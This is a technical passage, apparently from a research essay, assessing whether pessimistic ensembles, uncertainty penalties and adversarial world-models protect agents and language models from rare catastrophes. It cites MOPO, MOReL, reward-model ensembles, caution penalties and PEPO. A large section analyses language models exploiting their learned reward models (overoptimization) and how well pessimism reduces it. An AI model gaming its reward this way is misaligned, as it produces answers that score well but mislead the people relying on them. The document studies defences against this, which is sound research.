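His other reply is that an agent that won't act has failed in a mild way. This is convincing where a mentor can take over at once, as a backup driver can. Operators also notice this kind of failure sooner. If β is too high, they find out on the first day because the robot keeps asking, whereas if it is too low, nothing looks wrong until the robot drives onto the ice.

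## Can a handful of learned models stand in for every plausible world?

An agent can ask for help before a disaster only if at least one of its models predicts that the disaster could happen. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers enough world-models to cover a share β of its posterior, whereas an ensemble relies on disagreement among perhaps five neural networks.

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) defines a deep ensemble as a set of networks that share the same design, training objective and data, and differ only in their random initial weights. Some engineers also shuffle the data differently for each network. A network may predict the next observation and reward, so that the agent can simulate its plans step by step, or it may predict the long-run value of an action directly.

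### From five predictions to one

Suppose five networks assign the frozen lake values of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, and all five assign the delivery robot's usual road a value of 0.60. The lake's values have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Engineers usually turn such a list into a pessimistic value by taking the minimum, a low quantile, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

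| Rule | Value of the ice | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (no pessimism) | 0.75 | Ice |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.61 | Ice |
| 10 percent quantile, interpolated | 0.58 | Road |
| Minimum | 0.50 | Road |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 0.47 | Road |

A quantile of five numbers can't fall below the lowest of them, however small the percentage. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation can give an estimate lower than any network's prediction, but the multiple would have to be 5.3 to bring the estimate for the ice down to 0.

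With only two networks, the minimum is exactly the mean minus one standard deviation. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues use this in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to treat a popular two-network method as one setting on a scale from pessimism to optimism. No single setting was best, since an optimistic agent did better with a simulated running robot and a pessimistic one with a hopping robot. They therefore adjust the setting during training according to which earns more reward. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) likewise reports better performance when the program learns how to combine the predictions than when engineers fix the rule.

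Tuning on reward is sensible for performance but risky for safety. A robot that has never seen ice break has no experience that would favor the more pessimistic setting, so tuning may remove the caution that kept it on the road.

When the program applies the pessimism also matters. A value network learns from targets, each a reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Many programs compute one pessimistic target from the whole ensemble and train every network on it. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed mathematically, for extremely wide networks, that this can make the final values too high, because lowering a network's estimate in one situation may raise its estimate in another. In a simulation with random data, the intended pessimistic estimate was optimistic in 221 of 1,000 runs. The problem can't occur if each network learns from its own predictions and the program applies the pessimism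 afterwards.

Engineers who simulate whole journeys must also choose whether to keep one network for the whole journey or draw a new one at every step. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the two are not equivalent. Suppose one network in five predicts that the ice breaks immediately, and the crossing takes ten steps. Then 20 percent of simulated journeys end in the lake if each keeps the same network throughout, but 89 percent do if the program draws a new network at every step.

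### The chance of including the catastrophe

Suppose, generously, that each network is an independent draw from the exact posterior. If a catastrophe hypothesis has posterior weight p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so N draws include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Weight of the hypothesis | Chance that 5 networks include it | Chance that 100 networks include it | Networks needed for a 95% chance | The ideal agent always includes it if β is above |
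|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 63% | 299 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 2,995 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0005% | 0.01% | about 3 million | 0.999999 |

The ideal agent selects hypotheses by their weight, but whether the ensemble includes a given hypothesis depends on chance. Five networks have at least a 95 percent chance of including a hypothesis only if its weight is at least 0.45, and an agent doesn't need an elaborate form of pessimism to notice a danger that probable. Even the 2,000 networks that Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained would have only an 86 percent chance of including a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001.

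Drawing a new ensemble every morning would make things worse, because the robot could drive onto the ice on any morning when the ensemble lacks the hypothesis.

A larger ensemble also needs a stricter rule. Suppose 2,999 networks value the ice at 0.90 and one values it at 0. The minimum is 0, but the mean is 0.8997 and the standard deviation is 0.016. The robot would have to subtract more than 18 standard deviations from the mean before it preferred the road. When an ensemble is large enough to include a network that predicts a rare catastrophe, that network has almost no effect under the milder rules.

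A good reply to this argument is that an ensemble may not need to predict a catastrophe to avoid it. In the first table, no network predicts that the ice will break, yet the minimum keeps the robot on the road because one network is moderately uncertain about the ice. General uncertainty about anything unfamiliar could block many disasters that nobody has sampled. However, this protection depends on how valuable the alternatives are. If roadworks lowered the road's value to 0.45, the same robot would drive onto the ice, whereas an agent that considered model C would still value the ice at 0. The protection also requires the networks to be uncertain about the actions that are dangerous.

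### Why similar networks make the same mistakes

Sampling from the true posterior would produce each hypothesis in proportion to its weight. Training instead starts from random parameters and adjusts them until the network fits the data, so the result depends on which solutions this process tends to reach. The data contain no example of ice breaking, so nothing in training pushes a network towards predicting it. If the robot has driven across many empty car parks, all five networks may have learned that flat, open surfaces are fast to cross, and all five may confidently predict the same for the lake.

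In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied what disagreement between such models measures. They analyzed random feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. Each model had more adjustable parameters than there were data points, so it could fit the data perfectly. They proved that the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide model. The variance among the models' predictions is therefore the expected squared difference between the prediction of a finite model and that of the infinitely wide one.

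The disagreement measures how much a prediction would change if the model were bigger. Dern and colleagues conclude that it generally can't be interpreted as uncertainty in any standard statistical sense. If the infinitely wide model is wrong about the ice and the smaller models are already close to it, the smaller ones will agree on a wrong prediction. The proof is exact only for these simplified models trained without regularization. Experiments with real neural networks showed a similar but weaker pattern, and earlier experiments by other researchers had linked disagreement to model size.

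### Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence about pessimistic ensembles comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything out. Offline learning requires caution even when no catastrophe is possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained against a learned model searches for high predicted reward, so it exploits situations where the model overestimates reward.

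Two methods from 2020 made pessimism about learned models a standard answer. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model might be wrong. Let u be a function that, for every state and action, is at least as large as the model's true error. The penalized reward is r − λu, where λ is large enough to cover the effect of an error on all later rewards. Any policy then earns at least as much in reality as in the penalized model, which leads to this bound on the policy π̂ that the method learns:

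true value of π̂ ≥ the highest, over all policies π, of [true value of π − 2λ·ε(π)]

Here ε(π) is the expected discounted sum of u along the path that π takes in the learned model. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, because the model was trained on the situations that policy leads to. The learned policy should therefore do about as well as that policy or better.

The bound is correct, but it assumes that someone can supply u. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to the ice holding, but in reality the ice breaks. The model's error, measured by total variation distance, is then 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99, and the total discounted reward can be at most 100. A valid u would make the penalty for driving onto the ice at least 99, enough to rule it out. But to set u to 1 there, the designers would already have to know that the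 model is wrong about the ice, or treat the model as unreliable everywhere it lacks data.

The MOPO program replaces u with the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward. This mainly estimates randomness, and it can be small even when the networks disagree. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and let the user choose λ.

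Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a strict boundary instead of a gradual penalty. Their theory requires a detector that marks a state and action as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. In the pessimistic model, any unknown action leads to a permanent halt with the lowest possible reward. If rewards lie between −R and R, every policy satisfies:

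pessimistic value ≤ true value + 2R·D/(1 − γ) + 2γR·α/(1 − γ)²

D is the distance between the true and the learned distribution of starting states. Even with D = 0 and a perfect detector, small errors add up. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the pessimistic value could be too high by 19.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. With α = 0.01, it could be too high by 198, so the bound would rule out almost nothing.

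The MOReL program has no such detector. It trains four networks and marks an action as known if the largest difference between any two predictions is below a threshold that the engineers tune. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the program still marks the action as known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a variant whose set of known actions is easier to construct, but that guarantee doesn't cover a program that identifies known actions by how much its networks disagree.

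Both programs worked well on average in simulated walking and running tasks. MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. On a separate benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37. In the MOReL experiments, the pessimistic value never rose far above the true one, as the theory predicts. But the penalty didn't always help. On one dataset for the hopping robot, MOPO scored 24, while the same kind of agent without a penalty scored 56 and simple imitation of the data scored 112.

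These average results are good, but the program that produced them has no guarantee. Even the theoretical bounds concern total reward, so they limit catastrophes only to the extent that catastrophes reduce it. Researchers still use disagreement penalties. For example, *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest difference between its networks' predictions to measure uncertainty in games with several players.

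### Does disagreement track real error?

The missing guarantee would matter less if disagreement reliably rose with the model's true error. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested this by training models of a simulated running robot on one dataset and testing them on data from other policies. The rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that two measures put all cases in the same order and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

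They then trained policies in the models without any penalty, selected the five whose returns the models overestimated most, and replayed their simulated steps in the true environment. The correlation fell to 0.61, though for the hopping robot it stayed at 0.79. For at least one of the robots, disagreement was less informative about the errors that a policy had learned to exploit.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published five-network model of a four-legged robot, whose designers use disagreement between the networks as a penalty. Over simulations of 100 steps, this disagreement had an excellent rank correlation with true error, at 0.90. But in a calibrated model, the truth should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction 68 percent of the time. Here it did so 4.6 percent of the time, and only 16 percent of the time even one step ahead.

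Singh traces part of the problem to the design. The five networks share most of their layers and 89 percent of their parameters, so their predictions can't differ over anything the shared layers leave out. After every simulated step, the program also continues all five from their average prediction, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent.

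A poor scale matters because a pessimistic agent weighs its doubts against the value of the alternatives. One step ahead, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large for correct coverage, so an engineer who subtracted two standard deviations would in effect be subtracting 0.3. No single multiplier can fix this, because the required factor grows to 31 at 100 steps. Using a separate factor for each simulation length restored coverage at one standard deviation, but at 100 steps two standard deviations contained the truth only 84 percent of the time, instead of the expected 95 percent. Very large errors, which matter most for safety, were still more common than the rescaled spread implied.

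Singh's test covers one robot with one gait, in ten 20-second recordings that may have been in the model's training data. Singh also didn't train a policy, so the effect of the poor scale on behavior is unknown.

The ranking also fails in other systems. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five networks that predict how images of a simulated running robot will change. The rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the robot's actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 when the actions were random, and so unlike the training data. Disagreement therefore gave almost no indication of error in unfamiliar conditions, where a pessimistic agent needs it most.

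This is not true of every model. In tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar conditions, Vakalis found correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 for two other families. Adding a score for how far a situation is from the training data, with the same formula for each family, slightly improved the ranking in the first family but slightly worsened it in the other two.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement between networks can shrink while the error grows. They studied models in the style of Dreamer, an agent that compresses camera images into an internal state and plans by simulating how that state will change. They trained models on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task and five networks to measure disagreement, and simulated 50 steps ahead. Simulations that began in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones, where the networks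 agreed again, even when the real robot would have done something else. If the familiar states also had high rewards, the model overestimated the return.

A delivery robot with this flaw might simulate driving onto the ice, show some uncertainty for a few steps, and then simulate being back on an ordinary road. Models that work directly with a robot's joint positions and speeds usually fail more visibly, because their predictions become erratic and disagree more. Berger and colleagues present their picture of the drift as a qualitative observation, so it is not yet clear how common the drift is.

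*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theorem with conditions under which disagreement among the learned models stays above a fixed positive level outside the training data. That would rule out complete agreement on unfamiliar inputs, but a safety argument also requires the disagreement to be large enough to cover the models' error.

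### Making the networks differ

The simplest way to get more disagreement is to share nothing between the networks. When Singh trained them separately, the gap between spread and error at 100 steps shrank by a factor of about 1.8, but this took 3.5 times as many parameters. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that more efficient ensembles with shared parts did well on easy offline tasks but failed on harder ones where separate networks succeeded. Bagging, an older technique, gives each network a different random sample of the data. Dern and colleagues note that it almost always helps small models but can harm ensembles of large neural networks.

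Osband and colleagues introduced random prior functions in 2018 to make ensembles more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Each member of the ensemble is the sum of a fixed random network and a second network, which is trained until the sum fits the data. Far from the data, training does not cancel out the random network, so the members give different predictions.

Suppose this makes the predictions for the ice vary around 0.75 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that any of five networks predicts a value of 0 or less for the ice is 3 percent. But the chance that at least one predicts a value below the road's 0.60 is 84 percent, and one such prediction is enough to keep the robot off the lake. If the standard deviation were 0.1, that chance would be 29 percent. The robot's safety depends on how large the engineers make the random part, much as the ideal agent's safety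 depends on β.

The search for high reward then favors options that the networks overrate. If the robot has ten untried options, all disastrous, and the predictions for each vary independently, there is an 82 percent chance that there is at least one that all five networks rate above the road. Using fifteen networks would reduce this to 4 percent. Fifteen is far fewer than the 2,995 needed to sample one specific catastrophe, so general doubt is the more promising use of an ensemble. But the calculation assumes that the networks err independently, and a planner choosing among millions of plans has many more chances to find a mistake they share.

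Engineers can also train each network to fit the labeled examples while rewarding it for differing from the others on unlabeled inputs from new situations. In CoinRun, for example, they could add pictures of levels with the coin in the middle, without giving the right move. One network might then learn to run to the wall and another to run to the coin, and their disagreement could prompt the agent to ask for help before it passed the coin.

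Rewarding models for disagreeing can uncover explanations that fit the data but that ordinary training would never reach. However, the amount of disagreement then depends on the strength of the reward, so it no longer indicates how plausible each explanation is. If the reward is too strong, the robot will doubt every new street. The method also covers only the situations in the pictures that the engineers include. Pictures of frozen lakes would help with the ice, but a bridge that becomes dangerous next year may look the same in every picture.

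## Does pessimism stop language models from exploiting their reward models?

Developers of language models face a version of the delivery robot's problem. They use a learned score to train a model or to choose among its answers, and searching for a high score turns up answers that score higher than they should. Unlike the robot's designers, these developers can often check the chosen answers afterwards, so they can measure whether pessimism helps.

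### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons. A judge, either a person or another language model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned model that scores responses in place of the judge. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the score. The judge picks the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95 percent of the time when they differ by 3.

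The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for departing from the original model.

Both methods can lead to overoptimization, in which the learned reward rises while the true quality it stands for falls. Suppose one response in 200 is wrong but has some feature that earns it the highest score. The program returns such a response whenever one is among its N candidates, which has a 2 percent chance of happening when N = 4 and a 92 percent chance when N = 512. The same arithmetic explains why a small ensemble is likely to miss a rare hypothesis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that true quality first rises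 and then falls as N grows.

Pessimism should help because reward models learn from ordinary responses, so their scores for unusual ones are less reliable. Lowering uncertain scores should prevent an unusual response from being chosen only because the reward model overestimated it.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the most direct form of pessimism in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained ensembles of five reward models and combined the scores pessimistically, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgment and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling, the pessimistic scores almost eliminated overoptimization and improved the final result by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement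 learning, they reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a small penalty for departing from the original model prevented it.

As with ensembles of world-models, taking the minimum helps only if at least one member doesn't overrate the bad answer. If the judges whose comparisons trained the reward models tended to prefer padded answers, all five models might overrate a padded, wrong answer.

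In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not remove it, because all the members made similar errors. For example, language models trained for helpfulness learned to write their answers as lists, whichever member scored them. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training, but separate pretraining takes more compute.

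### Staying close to ordinary responses

Two later approaches each need only one reward model. One, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), helps prevent exploitation by limiting how far the distribution of selected responses can move from what the language model normally writes.

Let π(y) be the probability that the language model writes response y, and let q(y) be the probability that the program returns it. The coverage number C is the sum of q(y)²/π(y) over all responses. It equals 1 if the program returns an ordinary response without selecting, and it grows as the program more often returns responses that the model rarely writes. If the reward model's root-mean-square error over ordinary responses is ε, then its average error over the returned responses is at most ε√C.

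Best-of-N sampling can't make any response more than N times as probable, so C is at most N. With scores between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, the average error is at most 0.2 for N = 16. For N = 512 the limit is 1.13, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

Huang and colleagues' method directly discourages a large C by penalizing the χ²-divergence, which equals C − 1. They prove that the method performs as well as possible, given a reward model that is accurate on average over the language model's own responses, and that its quality doesn't fall as N grows. Such a reward model can still make large errors on rare responses, but the limit on C keeps those responses rare.

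However, the method treats all unusual responses alike, including unusually good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this makes it too conservative, and that it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N. Block worked on both papers.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block lower the score of each response separately. They call their method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that gives a reinforcement learning agent a bonus for reaching situations it can't yet predict.

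A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the internal features that the reward model computes when it reads a response. The researchers train the predictor on typical responses, so it should make larger errors on atypical ones. The program uses the squared error as its measure of uncertainty:

pessimistic score of y = r(y) − λ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²

Here T(y) stands for the reward model's features, P(y) for the predictor's guess, and λ for the strength of the penalty.

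The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with up to 512 responses per question. They trained the predictor only on the model's responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, but also used it on harder math and a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512, with the best result at any N in brackets.

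| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 81.1 (82.6) | 80.3 (81.3) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 11.0 (18.5) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from overoptimization. At N = 512, it raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and cut the drop from peak accuracy to 1.5 points, from 7.7 without it.

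On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than being pessimistic about it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined score still lost 7.5 points between its peak and N = 512, because a high enough reward could outweigh the penalty. A fixed penalty gives no protection against a reward model whose errors are larger than the designers expected.

Choosing responses by the penalty alone, which does not measure quality, also came within a point of the combined score on GSM8K. This method returns the most familiar response, so the experiment supports a preference for familiar responses more than a particular way of being pessimistic about rewards.

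Part of the gain appears to come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a set format, and Yu and colleagues explain that on easy problems the penalty filters out responses that ignore this instruction. In one example, a long wrong answer about laundry ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. They think the predictor flagged it because it lacked the usual format. Wrong answers in that format would be harder to catch.

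The choice of features and predictor also affects accuracy. When a random network's features replaced the reward model's, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the original version in the same test. Predictors with lower error also tended to work worse. One that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the error of the simplified versions, but it reached only 78 to 80 percent accuracy, while they reached 81 to 82 percent. A predictor that learns too well can also reproduce the features of unusual responses, and then its error no longer identifies them as unusual. The training does not make the predictor's error match the reward model's actual error, so the penalty is not a calibrated bound on true quality.

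### What the theorem about caution assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N sampling in a simplified setting. Each response is a list of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and the true reward is a weighted sum of some of them. The learned reward gets those weights right but adds a spurious term that depends on other numbers in the list.

Suppose a response's quality x and length z are independent standard normal variables. The true reward is x, but the learned reward is x + z. With N = 512 candidates, the best one has an expected quality of about 3.04. Best-of-N sampling picks the candidate with the highest x + z. Half the variance in that sum comes from length, which doesn't affect the true reward, so the expected quality of the chosen response is 3.04/√2, or about 2.15.

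If we subtract |z| as a penalty for unusual length, the score equals x when z is positive and is less than x when z is negative, so it never exceeds the true reward. About half of the 512 candidates have a positive z. The best of those has an expected quality of about 2.8, so the program's choice has an expected quality of at least that.

In the general theorem, the cautious program's expected shortfall from the best candidate stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N. The best candidate's quality keeps growing as N increases, so the shortfall becomes a negligible fraction of it, whereas best-of-N sampling loses a fixed fraction however large N gets.

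This explains how a penalty can help, but the setting leaves out the decline in quality that the experiment measures. In the theorem, the true quality of best-of-N sampling also keeps growing with N, only more slowly, whereas on BIG-Bench Hard it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

The theorem also requires λ to be at least as large as the spurious part of the reward, whose size the designers would have to know or guess. And it assumes that the predictor learns only from responses without the spurious features, so that unfamiliar responses are those where the reward model may be wrong. In the experiment, the predictor learned from whatever the language model wrote, including its mistakes. An error that the language model makes often therefore looks familiar and gets almost no penalty, even if the reward model overrates it.

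### The worst case over several trained models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the aim is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from a starting model, π₀, then the ideal policy π satisfies r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant, where r(y) is the reward for response y. The language model's probabilities therefore contain an implicit reward. For example, if β is 0.1 and training makes one response ten times as probable while another keeps its probability, the first response's implicit reward is 0.23 higher than the second's.

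DPO can overoptimize as well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after DPO, with another language model as the judge. The trained model's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell considerably. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest didn't solve this, because the loss predicted the win rate poorly.

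Their alternative, PEPO, works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into L separate parts and train one copy of the language model on each. The training corrects for small samples. In the theoretical version, if one response beat another in three comparisons out of three, the correction divides by two more than the number of comparisons, so the estimated win rate is 3/5 instead of 1.
2. For each possible response, take the lowest probability that any copy gives it, after an adjustment that puts the copies on the same scale.
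3. Rescale these minimums to add up to 1, and draw a response from the result.

Suppose there are two copies and three possible responses, and the copies need no adjustment.

| Response | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 71% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14% |

A real language model has too many possible responses to add up the minimums. The program can instead draw a response from copy 1 and accept it with a probability equal to that response's minimum divided by copy 1's probability for it. It always accepts A and C but accepts B only a quarter of the time. Overall, it accepts 70 percent of draws, which is the sum of the minimums. It rejects more draws when the copies disagree more.

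### The bound, and how far it reaches

Barla and colleagues prove a bound on how far PEPO falls short of any comparison policy in true reward minus the KL penalty. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and some powers of R, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than about

√(C·e^R·|X|·|A|²·ln(1/δ)/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, |X| the number of possible prompts, |A| the number of possible responses and R the largest possible reward. C is again a coverage number, but this time it compares the comparison policy with the distribution that produced the training data.

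In one small test, the data contained three actions with probabilities of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. For a policy that always takes the second action, C is 1/0.93, or about 1.08. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the largest C of any policy, which here is 1/0.03, or about 33. If an action never appears in the data, this largest C is infinite. PEPO's bound only requires the data to cover a good policy, and it then guarantees results nearly as good as that policy's.

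Developers can also use PEPO without knowing how the data was generated. This is a practical advantage because they often train on responses from other companies' models. Huang and colleagues' 2024 method, χ²PO, has a similar guarantee but assumes that the data came from the starting model. When the starting model in the small test gave 99.95 percent of its probability to a bad action, χ²PO treated that action as well covered by the data and failed. PEPO still found the best action once it had enough data.

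For language, however, the factor |A|² makes the bound useless. Even if there were only one prompt and every response had ten tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give about 10⁴⁵ possible responses, and the bound would require more than 10⁹⁰ comparisons. The theorem also needs L to be at least 3.5·ln(|X||A|²/δ) for the minimum to be reliably pessimistic, which in this example would mean at least 737 copies at δ = 0.05.

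The program that Barla and colleagues ran on large models differs from the one in the theorem:

| | Theorem | Large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | A finite list | Up to 1,024 tokens of text |
| Copies | 32 for one prompt and 20 responses, at δ = 0.05 | 2 to 4 |
| Correction for small samples | Depends on the number of comparisons | The same everywhere |
| Minimum | Once per response | Once per token |

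With three copies, the proof allows a 42 percent chance that the minimum overestimates the win rate for a given pair of responses. More copies didn't help in practice because each one had less data. In a test with 20 possible responses, three copies did best.

Barla and colleagues prove that taking a new minimum at every token is at least as pessimistic as taking one minimum for the whole response. But extra pessimism moves the estimates further below the truth, which weakens the performance bound. The difference between the two methods resembles the difference between Cohen and Hutter's algorithm and their definition.

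The responses that matter most for safety are those never compared in the data. If a copy has no comparisons for a pair of responses, the proof allows the copy's estimate for that pair to take any value, so training gives no reason to expect a low one. Protection then depends on the copies happening to disagree.

The copies of the reward model may not disagree much. They share one frozen language model and differ only in small adapters, which add about 0.5 to 1.5 percent more parameters. This is close to the kind of ensemble that takes less compute, which Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective. The copies also learned from a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better responses. Splitting such data makes the random errors differ between the parts, but every part contains GPT-4's biases.

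The average results were still good. The researchers measured how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 varied prompts.

| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are the best results from any pass through the data, so they don't measure overoptimization. PEPO's win rate leveled off with two or three copies, while DPO's fell, which is better evidence on that question. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so the "true" quality in this test is another model's rating, and a bias it shares with GPT-4 would look like success.

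### What a better average shows about safety

All these experiments measure averages. In the math tests, an answer that is off by one and an answer that does serious harm would both count as wrong. A method could raise accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent while making harmful answers more common, as long as they remained rare. The 805 prompts used to test PEPO are also too few to reveal a rare failure.

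Best-of-N sampling has a simple safety guarantee that doesn't depend on pessimism. If the language model writes a disastrous response once in a million attempts, choosing among 512 responses can raise the probability to at most 512 in a million, however bad the reward model is. A smaller N gives a better guarantee. The caution penalty could lower the probability further, but only if disastrous responses look unusual, and a fluent medical answer with a misplaced decimal point looks much like a correct one.

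A bound on average reward also only weakly limits how often disasters happen. Suppose good answers earn 1 and disasters earn 0, and a theorem limits the average shortfall to 0.01. Up to one answer in a hundred could then be a disaster. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require a bound 10,000 times smaller. Since PEPO's bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, that would take 100 million times as many comparisons.

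Giving disasters a far lower reward to fix this would greatly increase the data that PEPO's bound requires. The bound contains e^R, so increasing the range of rewards, R, from 1 to 100 multiplies the required data by about 10⁴³. Barla and colleagues note a conjecture that this exponential factor is unavoidable when learning from fixed data.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is 10 lower than the alternative's loses 99.995 percent of comparisons, and one whose reward is 20 lower loses almost every one. Judges' choices therefore contain hardly any information about which response is a nuisance and which is a catastrophe. A pessimistic agent needs that information to weigh a small risk of disaster against an ordinary benefit.

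Ebtekar and Cohen cite Xu and colleagues (2025) as a demonstration of how to train pessimism into neural networks, though in a different context from their own. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent depends on accurate estimates of the tiny probabilities of unseen disasters. Success at the much easier task of improving the average choice among ordinary responses is little evidence that a network can estimate those probabilities.

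The tests of caution and PEPO also involved single answers to written prompts, from models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only reasoning. An agent's actions change the situations it faces later. A penalty on unusual text protects against dangerous actions only if they look unusual before the agent takes them.

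Neither program can hand a decision to a mentor. Best-of-N sampling returns the response with the highest pessimistic score even when every candidate scores terribly, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent defers when its best plan is worth 0. Barla and colleagues suggest that the program could answer "I do not know" when the copies disagree so much that it keeps rejecting its draws, which would be closer to deferral. In their experiments, however, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training continued, and the program often used up its limit of about 16 attempts per answer, so a well-trained ensemble following that rule would often have refused to answer. Subtracting a small multiple of the copies' standard deviation from their mean, instead of taking the minimum, brought the acceptance rate back to about 80 percent, but only by making the program less pessimistic.

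## Can a trained adversary find the worst plausible world?

An ensemble includes a rare danger only if one of its networks happens to predict it. In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests training a single world-model, which he calls the adversary, to look for the danger instead. Training pushes the adversary to predict as little reward for the agent as possible, but it must still fit the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model does. The agent then trains inside this model, so it learns a policy for the worst world its data allow.

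### The game as a formula

Let L(M) be the total loss of a world-model M, L* the lowest loss of any model, and V_M(π) the value of policy π in M. The agent looks for the policy that achieves:

the highest, over all policies π, of [the lowest V_M(π) over all models M with L(M) ≤ L* + κ]

The fit limit, κ, plays the role of β. Cohen lets the loss include a penalty for complicated models. If that penalty reflects the prior and the rest of the loss is the usual log loss, a model whose loss is κ nats above the best model's has e^(−κ) times the best model's posterior weight. In the delivery robot's original table, model A (the ice holds) has a weight of 0.90 and model C (the ice breaks) has 0.01, so C's loss is ln 90 (about 4.5) nats higher than A's.

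If the search is exact and the agent defers whenever every plan has a worst case of 0, the 2020 safety bound still holds, with e^(−κ) in place of 1 − β. The best model's weight is at most 1, so the limit admits every catastrophe twin with a weight of at least e^(−κ). At κ = 13.8, an exact adversary always finds a twin with a weight of one in a million, but an ensemble of any practical size would almost certainly miss it.

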